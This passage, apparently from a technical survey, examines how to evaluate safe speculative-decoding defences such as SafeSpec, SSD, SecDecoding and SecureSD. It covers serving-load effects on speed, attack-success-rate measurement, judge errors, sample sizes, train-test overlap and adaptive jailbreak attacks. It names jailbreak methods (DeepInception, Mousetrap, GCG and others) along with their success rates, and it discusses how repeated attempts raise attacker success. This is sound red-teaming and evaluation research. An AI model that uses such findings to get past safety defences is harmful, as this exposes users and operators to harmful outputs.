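As R × C₂ approaches 1, the server nears capacity and the time per request rises steeply. Speculative decoding lowers C₁ because the large model runs fewer times per answer. It usually raises C₂ because the server also processes drafts that it later rejects.

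Suppose speculation halves C₁ and raises C₂ by 20 percent. On an idle server, requests finish twice as fast. At 50 percent of the load that plain decoding can handle, the speedup is 1.6, and at 70 percent it is 1.07. At 75 percent it is 0.8, so plain decoding would be faster.

By the same formula, a defence can slow requests more on a busy server than in a test with one request at a time. If it adds 5 percent to both C₁ and C₂, it adds 5 percent to the time per request on an idle server, 11 percent at half load and 31 percent at 80 percent load. Kong and colleagues didn't test safety defences, so these figures are an extrapolation.

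Measurements from real serving software mostly show the same decline in speedup. Liu and colleagues found that the speedup from an EAGLE drafting head for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K fell from 1.73× to 1.21× as batch size rose from 1 to 128. Drafting several alternative continuations at once helped at batch size 1, but the widest version was slower than plain decoding by batch size 64. In *Nightjar* (2025), speculation performed up to 30 percent worse than plain decoding at high load.

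Speedups don't always shrink as batch size grows. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) reports larger speedups at large batch sizes for Llama 3.1 8B but smaller ones for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. Kong and colleagues also found that the speedup can grow with load if the target model accepts nearly every drafted token. So an operator can't apply a standard discount to a published figure.

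SafeSpec's published speeds are hard to apply to other setups because Xu and colleagues report using six NVIDIA A800 GPUs but don't give the batch size or the serving software. Zhang and colleagues processed 32 requests at a time, so we can learn little about the two methods from the difference between their 1.05x and SafeSpec's 0.87x on jailbreaks.

### Settings that can change the result

**Hardware and model size.** Parameter counts are a poor guide to running time. Liu and colleagues estimate that a draft model with 0.6 billion parameters takes 37.5 percent as long per pass as an 8-billion-parameter target, despite being 7.5 percent of the size. A 1-billion-parameter draft model takes 12.5 percent as long as a 70-billion-parameter target running on four processors. Drafting three tokens therefore takes 113 percent as long as a target pass in the first pair and 38 percent as long in the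 second. A small safety model may also take longer than its size suggests.

**Serving software.** Abramovich and colleagues found higher peak throughput with TensorRT-LLM than with vLLM. They disclose that they work for NVIDIA, which develops TensorRT-LLM. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) warns against ranking methods using results from different engines. Comparing a defence tested in research code with a baseline tested in optimised software would have the same problem.

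In SPEED-Bench, average speedups at a batch size of 32 ranged from 0.29x for drafting by copying word sequences from earlier text to 1.90x for EAGLE-3, though the two methods were tested on different target models. A draft length chosen for one request at a time is usually too long for a busy server.

Each system in a comparison should use the draft length that makes it fastest. Suppose a draft pass takes a fifth of the time of a target pass, and a defence lowers the acceptance rate from 0.8 to 0.5. With four-token drafts, the speedup falls from 1.87 to 1.08, so the defence seems to add 74 percent to generation time. If the defended system uses two-token drafts instead, its speedup is 1.25 and the added time is 49 percent.

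Measuring speed requires timing the decoding, because a higher acceptance rate doesn't always shorten the time per token. *FASER* (2026) found this when it tested a pair of Qwen3 models at batch sizes from 16 to 256.

In SPEED-Bench, a 1-billion-parameter draft model sped up Llama 3.3 70B by a factor of 1.60 at temperature 0 but only 1.15 at temperature 1. A test that uses greedy decoding can therefore overstate the speed of a service that samples its answers. Random tokens, which some engineers use as test prompts, overstated throughput with speculation by an average of 23 percent, partly because models often respond to nonsense with a stock reply that is easy to draft.

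**Output limits.** *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) uses a common setup that runs one request at a time, generates 512 tokens per prompt and excludes the time spent reading the prompt. This is reasonable for comparing drafting methods, but it would hide most of the time a prompt defence adds. If every answer must be 512 tokens long, a refusal also takes as long as a full answer. Liu and colleagues instead allowed up to 8,192 tokens, and 32,768 for difficult reasoning problems, so that most answers could end naturally. For safety defences, natural endings are better because the difference in length between a refusal and a full answer is part of what the test should measure.

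## How should safety and quality be measured when a method also claims speed?

An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret unless the reader knows the requests, attacks, number of attempts and judge used to measure it. If any of these differ, two papers can report very different ASRs for equally safe systems. Many tests of fast, safe decoding also use too few prompts to detect a small loss of safety, or quality tasks too easy to show the influence of a weak draft model.

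### What an attack success rate depends on

Two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). They found that published comparisons often don't meet this condition.

The requests in a safety test may not all be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, in which models complied with 31 to 52 percent of them without any jailbreak. Some were innocuous, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A defence can lower its attack success rate (ASR) on such a set by refusing harmless questions.

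The number of attempts can matter even more. Another study reported ASRs of 89 percent for one attack on a Llama 2 model and 31 percent for another. The first attack got 392 answers per request and effectively succeeded if any of them was harmful, while the second got only one answer. Even if each answer had just a 1 percent chance of being harmful, at least one of the 392 would be harmful 98 percent of the time.

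The choice of attacks also affects the average. In the SafeSpec tests, success rates against the undefended DeepSeek model ranged from 19 to 80 percent across the seven attacks. Replacing one or two of them could therefore change the average by several points, even if the model stayed the same.

Human graders are expensive, so most researchers use a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a general-purpose language model to decide which answers are harmful. Xu and colleagues don't appear to name the judge for their SafeSpec tests or give the number of attempts per prompt, which makes their attack success rates hard to compare with those from other studies.

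### What the standard benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | Contents | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests | ASR, after researchers apply an attack to the requests | Each request counts for a full percentage point |
| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests, sorted by subject, and a classifier | ASR, for comparing attacks and defences | The classifier's accuracy varies with the model and attack |
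| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests and a judge that scores answers | Whether an answer gives real help with the request | The judge can flag many harmless answers |
| XSTest | 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous | Over-refusal | The result depends on how researchers count refusals |

Researchers often combine these prompt sets. Zhang and colleagues took jailbreak prompts from both JailbreakBench and HarmBench, and their judge followed StrongREJECT's approach. Their attack success rates and SafeSpec's therefore come from different prompts, even though both studies used JailbreakBench.

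*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human graders. The researchers ran five attacks on four models with 100 HarmBench requests. People graded 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they considered only 1,437 (22 percent) harmful. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The graders counted an answer as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work, so an overly strict definition of harm can't explain the disagreement.

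The share of false alarms would probably be lower in an ordinary test. One of the attacks drew up to 10,000 answers per request, which gives a judge many chances to make a mistake.

The researchers also tested four other judges on a balanced sample of 2,746 of these answers, and the judges did little better than guessing. HarmBench's classifier was least accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain harmful requests, at 45 percent, and most accurate on those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, at 58 percent. These figures understate the judges' accuracy in normal use, because the sample excludes every answer that StrongREJECT's judge had rated safe. Most of those were probably clear refusals, which are easy to classify. The study also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT's judge missed.

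### How a judge's mistakes distort the result

Let t be the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected result is

measured ASR = t × true ASR + f × (1 − true ASR)

Suppose the judge counts 90 percent of successful attacks as successes (t = 0.9), along with 5 percent of failed ones (f = 0.05). If the true attack success rate (ASR) is 50 percent, the measured ASR is 47.5 percent, which is close enough for most purposes. But if a defence lowers the true ASR to 2 percent, the measured ASR is 6.7 percent, and nearly three quarters of the recorded successes are false alarms. This share grows as the defence improves.

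The same judge can also make different kinds of errors on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true ASR of 50 percent, and the judge labels about 80 percent of each system's answers correctly. Yet the measured ASR is 46 percent for the first system and 60 percent for the second, because the judge mostly misses harmful answers from the first and mostly marks harmless answers from the second as harmful. Decoding-time defences change the wording of answers, so they could easily cause a difference like this.

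Different judges can also disagree widely about the same answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier caught 97 percent of the harmful answers, while three general-purpose language models caught between 6 and 65 percent. By Gao's figures, for every 100 answers that people considered harmful, the classifier would flag about 117 in total, including some that people considered harmless, and the most lenient language model would flag about 7.

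Gao also added a one-sentence refusal before harmful answers, without changing anything else. This reversed the language models' verdicts in 39 to 88 percent of cases. A defence that makes a model apologise before it complies could therefore seem much safer than it is.

Over-refusal rates have the same weakness. To evaluate SSD, Wang, Zhu and Cheng counted Llama 2 7B's refusals on XSTest in two ways, by using a language model as the judge and by searching for typical refusal phrases.

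| Method | Over-refusal, language model judge | Over-refusal, phrase matching |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| SSD | 20.8% | 30.4% |
| SafeDecoding | 28.4% | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuning the large model | 29.6% | 49.2% |

SafeDecoding's over-refusal rate more than doubles when answers are judged by phrase matching instead of a language model, which moves it from slightly better than fine-tuning to much worse. SafeDecoding changes only the first two tokens, so an answer may start like a refusal and then help the user anyway. Phrase matching would count that answer as a refusal. If the request were harmful, it would count the same kind of answer as safe, so it can exaggerate both the protection a defence gives and the harm it does to ordinary users.

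Both *A Coin Flip for Safety* and Gao recommend multiplying the measured attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers that the judge missed. Correcting for both also requires dividing by the judge's true positive rate *t*, the share of harmful answers that it flags.

Researchers also have to measure the judge's precision separately for each system. In the example above, precision is 95 percent when the true ASR is 50 percent, but 27 percent when the true ASR is 2 percent. Correcting the defended system's score with the undefended model's precision would leave most of the false alarms in the score.

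The choice of judge also matters for methods like SafeSpec, whose safety head picks the safest of the 20 candidates and was trained on Qwen3Guard's labels. A judge that misses the same kinds of harm as Qwen3Guard will also miss the harmful answers that SafeSpec lets through. A judge unrelated to Qwen3Guard and checked against a sample of human labels would be more reliable.

### How many prompts a test needs

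On the DeepSeek model, 7 of the 100 prompts for one attack, Mousetrap, succeeded against SafeSpec. Another 100 prompts of the same kind would probably give a different number. The Wilson interval, a standard estimate of this uncertainty, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.07 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 3 to 14 percent. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. None of the 100 DeepInception prompts succeeded on the same model, but the interval still reaches 3.7 percent.

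SafeSpec's average ASR of 7 percent comes from 650 prompts. If the prompts were independent, the interval would narrow to about 5 to 9 percent. But six of the seven attacks use the same 100 requests from JailbreakBench, so they aren't independent. If a model fails to recognise one of these requests as harmful, several attacks may succeed with it, so the interval should probably be somewhat wider.

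It takes many more prompts to show that a faster system is as safe as the original. Suppose both systems have an ASR of 10 percent, and a researcher wants to rule out a difference of 3 points or more using the equivalence test described earlier. For an 80 percent chance of success, each system needs about

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 1,700 prompts

The value 1.645 comes from the 5 percent error limit on each of the two one-sided tests, and 1.282 comes from the 80 percent chance of passing both. With an ASR of 50 percent, the required number of attack prompts per system rises to about 4,800. None of the studies of exact or relaxed verification described here used that many.

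At an ASR of 2 percent, about 370 prompts would be enough, but a margin of 3 points would make little sense because a system could let through twice as many attacks and still count as equivalent.

Researchers need fewer prompts if they run both systems on the same ones and compare the answers in pairs. Only pairs with different verdicts contribute to the measured difference between the systems, so the share of such pairs replaces 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 (18 percent) in the formula. About 480 prompts are enough if 5 percent of the pairs differ, and about 190 if 2 percent differ.

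In Kadadekar's data for vLLM's "probabilistic" setting, only two to four of the 953 verdicts per model pair differed from those of the target model alone. About half of the prompts tested general knowledge, but even if all four differences were among the 468 safety prompts, the safety score would have changed by less than 1 point. This limit is stronger evidence than the study's own estimate of its sensitivity suggests.

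Paired answers can also reveal errors by the judge. A judge that gives different verdicts to identical answers is inconsistent. Counting these cases would help explain why Zhang and colleagues measured a higher jailbreak success rate with exact verification than with the target model alone.

Pairing helps less with defences that rewrite many answers, or with random sampling, because more of the verdicts then differ by chance.

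### What happens when an attacker tries again

Most of these tests seem to give the attacker one attempt per prompt, but a real attacker can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.07, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52 percent.

An average attack success rate (ASR) of 7 percent can hide large differences in how often repeated attempts succeed. If every request has a 7 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, about 52 percent of requests will succeed at least once in ten attempts, which is the highest possible figure for that average. If half of the requests have a 14 percent chance and the rest never succeed, the figure falls to 39 percent. If 7 percent of requests always succeed and the rest never do, it stays at 7 percent. A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish between these cases, so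 researchers need to run each prompt several times.

Sampling settings also affect the result. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests, using two Llama 2 models and a range of settings. The attack success rate for a single answer stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose steadily with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A method that seems equally safe at two temperatures in a single-attempt test may therefore be much less safe at the higher one if an attacker can try repeatedly.

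Faster generation also gives an attacker more attempts per hour. If plain decoding allows 10 attempts in a given time, a system that is 1.5 times as fast allows 15. With an ASR of 7 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success rises from 52 to 66 percent. The ASR per attempt would have to fall to 4.7 percent to cancel out the extra speed.

Decoding speed affects how many attempts an attacker can make. This matters most to someone who runs an open model on their own hardware, because commercial providers can limit requests per user, while an attacker without such a limit can send many at once. The relevant speed is the speed on attack prompts, where SafeSpec is slower than plain decoding and so gives an attacker slightly fewer attempts.

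### Did SafeSpec's training data overlap with its test?

Xu and colleagues trained SafeSpec's safety head on requests from AdvBench, after removing any that also appear in JailbreakBench. They used one of the seven test attacks, DeepInception, to create more training prompts, and added 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, which they excluded from the over-refusal test. The training data therefore didn't include the test prompts themselves, but it did include one of the test attacks and other prompts from XSTest.

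Across the six attacks other than DeepInception, SafeSpec's average ASR on Qwen3-32B is 8 percent, compared with 66 percent for the undefended model, so most of the protection carries over to attacks that were not in the training data. But excluding DeepInception shrinks SafeSpec's lead over SecDecoding from 15 percentage points to 9.

The separation may also have been incomplete. Removing the shared requests left 511 from AdvBench, but the researchers report 520 DeepInception prompts, the size of the full AdvBench set. If they applied the attack before removing the overlap, the head may have been trained on nine of the test requests in the same form as in the test. This could affect at most 9 of the 650 attack prompts.

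The effect on the over-refusal result is harder to estimate. XSTest has several prompts of each type, so training on 50 of them could help the head recognise the rest. As far as the paper shows, the other defences did not have this advantage. Testing on a different set of harmless prompts would show whether SafeSpec's over-refusal rate of 10 percent holds beyond XSTest.

Researchers can also overfit a method to a test by using that test to choose the method's settings. Xu and colleagues tried reading the hidden state from five layers of Qwen3-32B, using the same tests as in their main experiments. The middle layer gave an ASR of 4 percent and an over-refusal rate of 14 percent, while the final layer gave 7 and 10 percent. They kept the final layer, partly because they considered it the best balance. The differences are small, but in a fair test, researchers would choose such settings on one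 set of prompts and report results on another.

### What the evaluator should be able to adapt to

Fixed attack prompts make defences look stronger than they are because real attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that the attack success rate against one defence rose from 2 to 96 percent under adaptive testing. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports rates of up to 50 percent against defences that had done well on fixed prompts.

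For a fast decoding method, the evaluator should be able to adapt the test to the complete system, including these parts:

- **The draft model.** Under relaxed verification, or in a method like SSD, the draft model influences the answer. Prompts chosen for the target model alone may miss requests that the draft model handles badly.
- **The thresholds.** These include SafeSpec's minimum safety score and the leniency of a relaxed rule. The test should cover every setting that an operator is likely to use.
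- **The switching rule.** SSD decides after every seven tokens whether to change schemes, and SecureSD verifies strictly only at the start of an answer. The evaluator needs to know when protection is weaker.

Zhang and colleagues assumed in their main measurements that the attacker might know the target model's family, but not the draft model, verification rule or threshold. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of relaxed verification. An attacker who knows the full configuration might do more damage, so their attack success rates may understate the worst case.

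*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes adaptive testing as a prerequisite for credible safety claims, and cites several defences based on hidden states that failed under it. Xu and colleagues report no test adapted to SafeSpec's safety head.

The evaluator should also put the same effort into attacking every system, with equal numbers of attempts. Otherwise, the newest defence may seem the safest only because nobody has adapted an attack to it yet.

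### Which quality tasks to use

If the draft model already does a task well, the score will hardly fall even when the system relies too much on that model. The best tasks for detecting a loss of quality are therefore ones where the target model does much better than the draft. Wang, Zhu and Cheng point out that TinyLlama, the draft model, is very weak at GSM8K, so GSM8K was a demanding test for SSD and revealed a loss that general conversation scores had not shown.

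The next table shows Zhang and colleagues' retention rate for the SafeSpec results. This rate measures how much of the gap between the two models a method preserves.

| Target model | Task | Draft alone | Target alone | SafeSpec | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | GSM8K | 86% | 98% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH | 65% | 79% | 78% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA | 22% | 58% | 52% | 0.83 |
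| DeepSeek-R1 70B | GSM8K | 72% | 98% | 90% | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | MATH | 53% | 64% | 61% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | GPQA | 45% | 62% | 61% | 0.94 |

On Qwen, a 2-point loss on GSM8K is as large a share of the gap as a 6-point loss on GPQA. The GSM8K loss looks small mainly because the draft model already solves 86 percent of the problems. A narrow gap also makes the retention rate less precise, because one point changes it by 0.08 on GSM8K but by less than 0.03 on GPQA.

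Harder tasks are also more sensitive to the settings. When Xu and colleagues lowered the minimum quality score for a draft from 9 to 6, accuracy with Qwen fell by 6 points on GSM8K, 14 on MATH and 9 on GPQA.

Is the drop from 58 to 52 percent on GPQA real? The test, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 questions, so SafeSpec got about 12 fewer right. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

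√(0.58 × 0.42/198 + 0.52 × 0.48/198) ≈ 0.05

The 95 percent interval therefore runs from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 4. Exact speculative decoding, which in theory shouldn't change accuracy, scored 55 percent on the same test, so a difference of 3 points can easily arise by chance. SpecReason without the safety features scored 53 percent. The test gives no clear evidence that SafeSpec's safety check itself reduces accuracy, but it can't rule out a substantial loss for the whole system.

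Results for each question would help, because both systems answered the same ones. A net loss of 12 would be unlikely to be chance if the systems' outcomes differed on only about 30 questions, but it could easily be chance if they differed on 60. The researchers could also repeat the test. Detecting a 6-point drop with 80 percent power takes about 1,100 independent answers per system, or roughly six runs of the 198 questions. Repeated runs average out the randomness of generation, but they can't show how well the result applies to other science questions.

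Quality tests should also include long answers, such as proofs, programs and documents, with an output limit high enough not to cut them off. Mistakes can build up over hundreds of tokens, and the first-token tests used for SecDecoding can't detect this. With SecureSD, any damage to quality would appear after the strictly verified opening.

The last group of prompts should be harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as drug doses, sexual health, computer security and the history of genocide, because safety features are most likely to interfere with these. A refusal rate doesn't count answers that avoid refusing but are too vague to use, so graders should also rate how helpful and accurate each answer is compared with the undefended target model's answer to the same question.

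## How should safety, speed and quality be reported together?

Papers should report safety, speed and quality as separate numbers, all measured at the same settings. Combining them into a single score hides a choice about how much each one matters. That choice is unnecessary when one system is at least as good as another on all three, but this happens less often than it appears to in published comparisons.

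### When one system clearly beats another

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. An operator who cares only about those measures has no reason to choose the dominated system, however they weigh safety against speed. The Pareto frontier is the set of systems that no other system dominates.

Xu and colleagues claim that SafeSpec has a better frontier than earlier methods. To test this claim, the table gives their results for Qwen3-32B on three measures.

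| System | ASR | Over-refusal | Speed | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65% | 1% | 1.00x | Exact speculative decoding |
| Exact speculative decoding | 65% | 1% | 1.38x | – |
| SpecReason | 67% | 8% | 2.14x | SpecReason with Self-Reminder |
| Self-Reminder | 31% | 8% | 1.07x | – |
| RPO | 31% | 12% | 1.16x | SafeSpec |
| SpecReason with Self-Reminder | 34% | 4% | 2.18x | – |
| SpecReason with RPO | 31% | 16% | 2.21x | – |
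| SafeDecoding | 32% | 20% | 0.82x | SafeSpec and three others |
| SecDecoding | 22% | 42% | 0.61x | SafeSpec |
| SafeSpec | 7% | 10% | 2.06x | – |

SafeSpec dominates SafeDecoding, SecDecoding and RPO. It doesn't dominate SpecReason with Self-Reminder, which lets through almost five times as many attacks but refuses fewer harmless prompts and is slightly faster. Choosing between those two depends on how much safety matters relative to speed and answering harmless prompts.

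A poor defence can be on the frontier just because it does well on one measure. On the DeepSeek model, SecDecoding stopped practically no attacks, but it refused only 3 percent of harmless prompts, compared with SafeSpec's 12 percent, so SafeSpec doesn't dominate it there.

The small guard model that checks finished answers had an ASR of 2 percent and an over-refusal rate of 22 percent on Qwen, but its speed is missing. Whatever that speed is, neither the guard model nor SafeSpec can dominate the other, because the guard model stops more attacks and SafeSpec refuses fewer harmless prompts. The speed would still matter for other comparisons. For example, the guard model would dominate SecDecoding if it ran at 0.61x or more.

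### How accuracy and sampling error change the verdict

The more measures a comparison includes, the fewer systems dominate others. With only ASR and speed, two of the ten systems in the table, SafeSpec and SpecReason with RPO, are on the frontier. Adding over-refusal raises the number to five, and adding accuracy on GSM8K, MATH and GPQA raises it to eight.

SafeSpec scored 52 percent on GPQA, below SafeDecoding's 55 and SecDecoding's 56, so it dominates neither when all six measures are compared separately. Averaging the three accuracy scores puts SafeSpec level with SecDecoding at 75.3 percent and just above SafeDecoding at 75.0, so it dominates both again.

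Even rounding can change the result. With all six measures, only Self-Reminder dominates SafeDecoding, partly because its published ASR is 31 percent and SafeDecoding's is 32 percent. Averaging the figures for the seven separate attacks gives 32.0 percent for Self-Reminder and 31.9 percent for SafeDecoding, which would reverse the order.

It is sensible to report each measure as better, worse or undecided. On GPQA, SafeSpec answers about six fewer of the 198 questions correctly than SafeDecoding. This gap is well within sampling error, so the accuracy comparison is undecided.

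Sampling error also affects the comparison with Self-Reminder. SafeSpec fails to dominate Self-Reminder only because its over-refusal rate is 10 percent, compared with 8 percent for Self-Reminder. If the test used the 200 XSTest prompts left over from training, the two differ by four prompts, and the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 4 points in SafeSpec's favour to 8 points against it. SpecReason with Self-Reminder has a 6-point advantage over SafeSpec, which is more likely to be real because its interval runs from about 1 to 11 points.

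A researcher can also decide in advance to ignore losses below a certain size. Zhang and colleagues tested relaxed verification with and without SecureSD on Llama 3.3 70B. SecureSD raised or preserved the average retention rate on all four tests, but it lowered the speedup by just under 2 percent on programming and just over 1 percent on mathematics. It therefore dominates relaxed verification alone only if the researcher ignores speed losses below 2 percent. On Qwen3-32B, SecureSD lowered the speedup on jailbreak prompts by 12 percent, which exceeds that tolerance.

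Tolerances need care because small losses add up. If each version of a system may be 2 percent slower than the last, it could be 18 percent slower after ten updates.

Showing dominance also takes more data than showing a single improvement. If a test has an 80 percent chance of confirming that a system is no worse on each measure, and the measures are independent, the chance of confirming it on all six is 26 percent.

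### Four ways to summarise a trade-off

When each of two systems is better on some measure, a summary has to show what an operator gives up by choosing one over the other. As an example, the table compares the versions of SafeSpec that Xu and colleagues tried on Qwen3-32B, which read the hidden state from five different layers.

| Layer | ASR | Over-refusal | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 6% | 2.10x |
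| 8 | 15% | 6% | 2.11x |
| 16 | 5% | 11% | 2.05x |
| 32 | 4% | 14% | 2.03x |
| 64 (default) | 7% | 10% | 2.06x |

**A curve over settings** shows how much one measure worsens as another improves. Moving from layer 8 to layer 64 lowers the ASR by 8 points and raises over-refusal by 4. Moving from layer 64 to layer 32 raises over-refusal by another 4 points but lowers the ASR by only 3. Curves give the most information, but the researcher has to repeat every test at every setting. The curves of two methods can also cross, in which case neither method is better overall.

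Reporting **the fastest system within a safety limit** is closer to how an operator would decide. The fastest version uses layer 64 if the ASR must not exceed 10 percent, and layer 16 if the limit is 5 percent. With this approach, extra speed can't make up for an unacceptable loss of safety. It also needs a limit on over-refusal.

The disadvantage is that a tiny difference can decide which systems qualify. Layer 16 only just meets the 5 percent limit, and with 650 prompts its confidence interval runs from about 4 to 7 percent. Applying the limit to the upper end of the interval would be safer.

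**Safety at matched speed** is useful for comparing relaxed verification rules, which an operator can make faster or slower. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Qwen, LossySD and FSD both averaged a 1.56x speedup on prompt injections. The attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time with LossySD and 37 percent with FSD, so FSD looks better.

But the speeds match only on the attack prompts. On programming and mathematics problems, LossySD's average speedup was about 1.9x and FSD's about 1.6x. An operator with mostly harmless traffic would lose a sizeable amount of speed by choosing FSD. Researchers should therefore match speeds on harmless prompts, although some methods can't reach the chosen speed at any setting.

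**A weighted score** always produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks and 500 are harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Assume that it never refuses the rest. At the rates measured on Qwen, the two systems would make these mistakes:

| System | Harmful answers | Wrongful refusals | Score if a harmful answer counts once | Score if it counts ten times |
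|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSpec | 7 | 50 | 57 | 120 |
| SpecReason with Self-Reminder | 34 | 20 | 54 | 360 |

A lower score is better, so SpecReason with Self-Reminder wins narrowly with equal weights, and SafeSpec wins easily with the other weighting. The two tie when one harmful answer counts as much as about 1.1 wrongful refusals. If only 10 of the requests were attacks, they would tie at about 11.

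A weighted score is useful to an operator who knows their own traffic and can say how bad each mistake would be. A researcher usually knows neither, so a paper that publishes one should also give the numbers behind it. For most papers, a table of raw results and a curve showing how they change across settings would be more useful.

### What single settings and averages hide

Comparing methods at one setting each may mostly show how carefully the researchers chose those settings. The SafeSpec results, for example, include only one setting for SecDecoding, which had a high over-refusal rate on Qwen. A weaker adjustment might have lowered that rate but made the model somewhat less safe.

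The best setting can also differ between attacks. Wang, Zhu and Cheng varied the weight that SSD gives the small model in its Intersection scheme. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 increased the ASR from about 5 to 8 percent when answers started with harmful text. It lowered the ASR from 6 to 2 percent for the GCG attack, but that is only two fewer successes in 50 prompts. They didn't report speed or quality at these other settings, so an operator can't tell how the change would affect either.

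An average over attacks can also hide a different ranking. SafeSpec's ASR on Qwen is the lowest overall, but not for every group of attacks:

| Attacks included | SafeSpec | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 7% | 32% | 22% |
| CodeChameleon, ReNeLLM and Mousetrap | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| The other four | 5% | 51% | 35% |
| Worst single attack | 13% | 80% | 62% |

SafeSpec would have ranked last in a paper that tested only CodeChameleon, ReNeLLM and Mousetrap. Each method's result against its worst single attack is therefore worth reporting, since an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. On the DeepSeek model, SafeSpec and SafeDecoding differ by only 2 points on average, but their worst results are 14 and 30 percent, respectively.

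Reporting results for each attack also lets readers check the averages. For the SafeSpec version that draws one new candidate instead of 20, the published average on Qwen is 27 percent, but the seven attack rates average 22 percent. With the 4-billion-parameter draft model, SecDecoding's published average is 22 percent, but its attack rates average 26 percent. These look like clerical errors, and they don't change the main conclusion.

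Zhang and colleagues average each relaxed rule's results over its settings. These averages fairly summarise the rule's general behaviour, but an operator runs only one setting, which may be much safer or much faster than the average.

### Why the retention rate needs raw scores beside it

The same improvement produces a larger rise in the retention rate when the gap between the draft and target models is smaller. In the test with adapted attacks, SecureSD raised the share of attacks resisted by 19 percentage points on both pairs of models. The retention rate rose by 56 points on Qwen but 72 on Llama, because the gap between the models was 34 points for Qwen and only 26.5 for Llama.

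The retention rate can also be high when the target model itself resists attacks poorly. SecureSD's retention rate on Qwen in this test was 0.94, but nearly 40 percent of the attacks succeeded because the target model alone resisted only 62.5 percent.

The retention rate is misleading when the draft model is safer than the target, as it is by design in SSD. Suppose the target resists 30 percent of attacks, the draft 90 percent and the combined system 85 percent. The rate is then (85 − 90) / (30 − 90), or 0.08, which looks like a nearly total loss of performance even though the system is much safer than the target. If the two models are equally safe, the formula divides by zero.

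### A minimum report

The following list is a synthesis of what the comparisons so far require, not an existing standard. A paper that claims to make decoding both safe and fast should report at least:

- the speed of plain and speculative decoding, each with and without the defence
- the hardware, serving software, batch size and draft length
- speed on ordinary prompts, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and attacks
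- the ASR for each attack, with a confidence interval, the number of attempts and the judge
- the over-refusal rate
- the raw quality score on each task for the draft model, the target model and the full system
- the data used to train the defence and choose its settings, including any overlap with the tests
- one complete set of settings, held fixed across all the measurements above

Measuring safety, speed and quality at the same settings matters most, because otherwise a paper can take its safety result from a strict setting and its speed from a lenient one. For example, SecureSD needed 12 strict tokens to resist adapted attacks in testing, but Zhang and colleagues report speeds only for up to eight, so its speed with 12 is unknown.

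The report should also explain what any "overhead" figure includes. Zhang and colleagues found that SecureSD's own calculations add less than 0.001 percent to running time, but that figure excludes the time lost when strict verification rejects more tokens.

### What four papers report

The next table compares the papers on SSD, SecDecoding, SafeSpec and SecureSD with most of this list.

| Item | SSD | SecDecoding | SafeSpec | SecureSD |
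|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the four systems | Two of four | Three; no undefended speculation | Three; no plain decoding with the defence | All that apply |
| Speed by type of prompt | No; one combined figure | Attacks only | Yes, for SafeSpec itself | Yes |
| ASR by attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; only by broad type |
| Quality by task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as retention rates |
| Training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
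| Fixed settings | Differ between target models | One set | One set for the main tests | Longer strict opening in one test |

None of the main safety tables in these papers includes confidence intervals. The methods for judging answers also differ. Wang, Zhu and Cheng used the language model Qwen-max to judge SSD's answers, for example, while Wang, Liu and colleagues searched SecDecoding's answers for refusal phrases. Readers therefore can't rank the four methods by their published attack success rates.

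Zhang and colleagues report both their hardware and their batch size, Xu and colleagues only the hardware, and Wang, Zhu and Cheng neither.

Xu and colleagues provide the most complete results on over-refusal, covering both target models and all the main defences. Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested it on only one of their target models. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it, so it's unclear whether SecureSD also brings back unnecessary refusals when it restores the target model's behaviour at the start of an answer. Running XSTest with and without SecureSD would show this.
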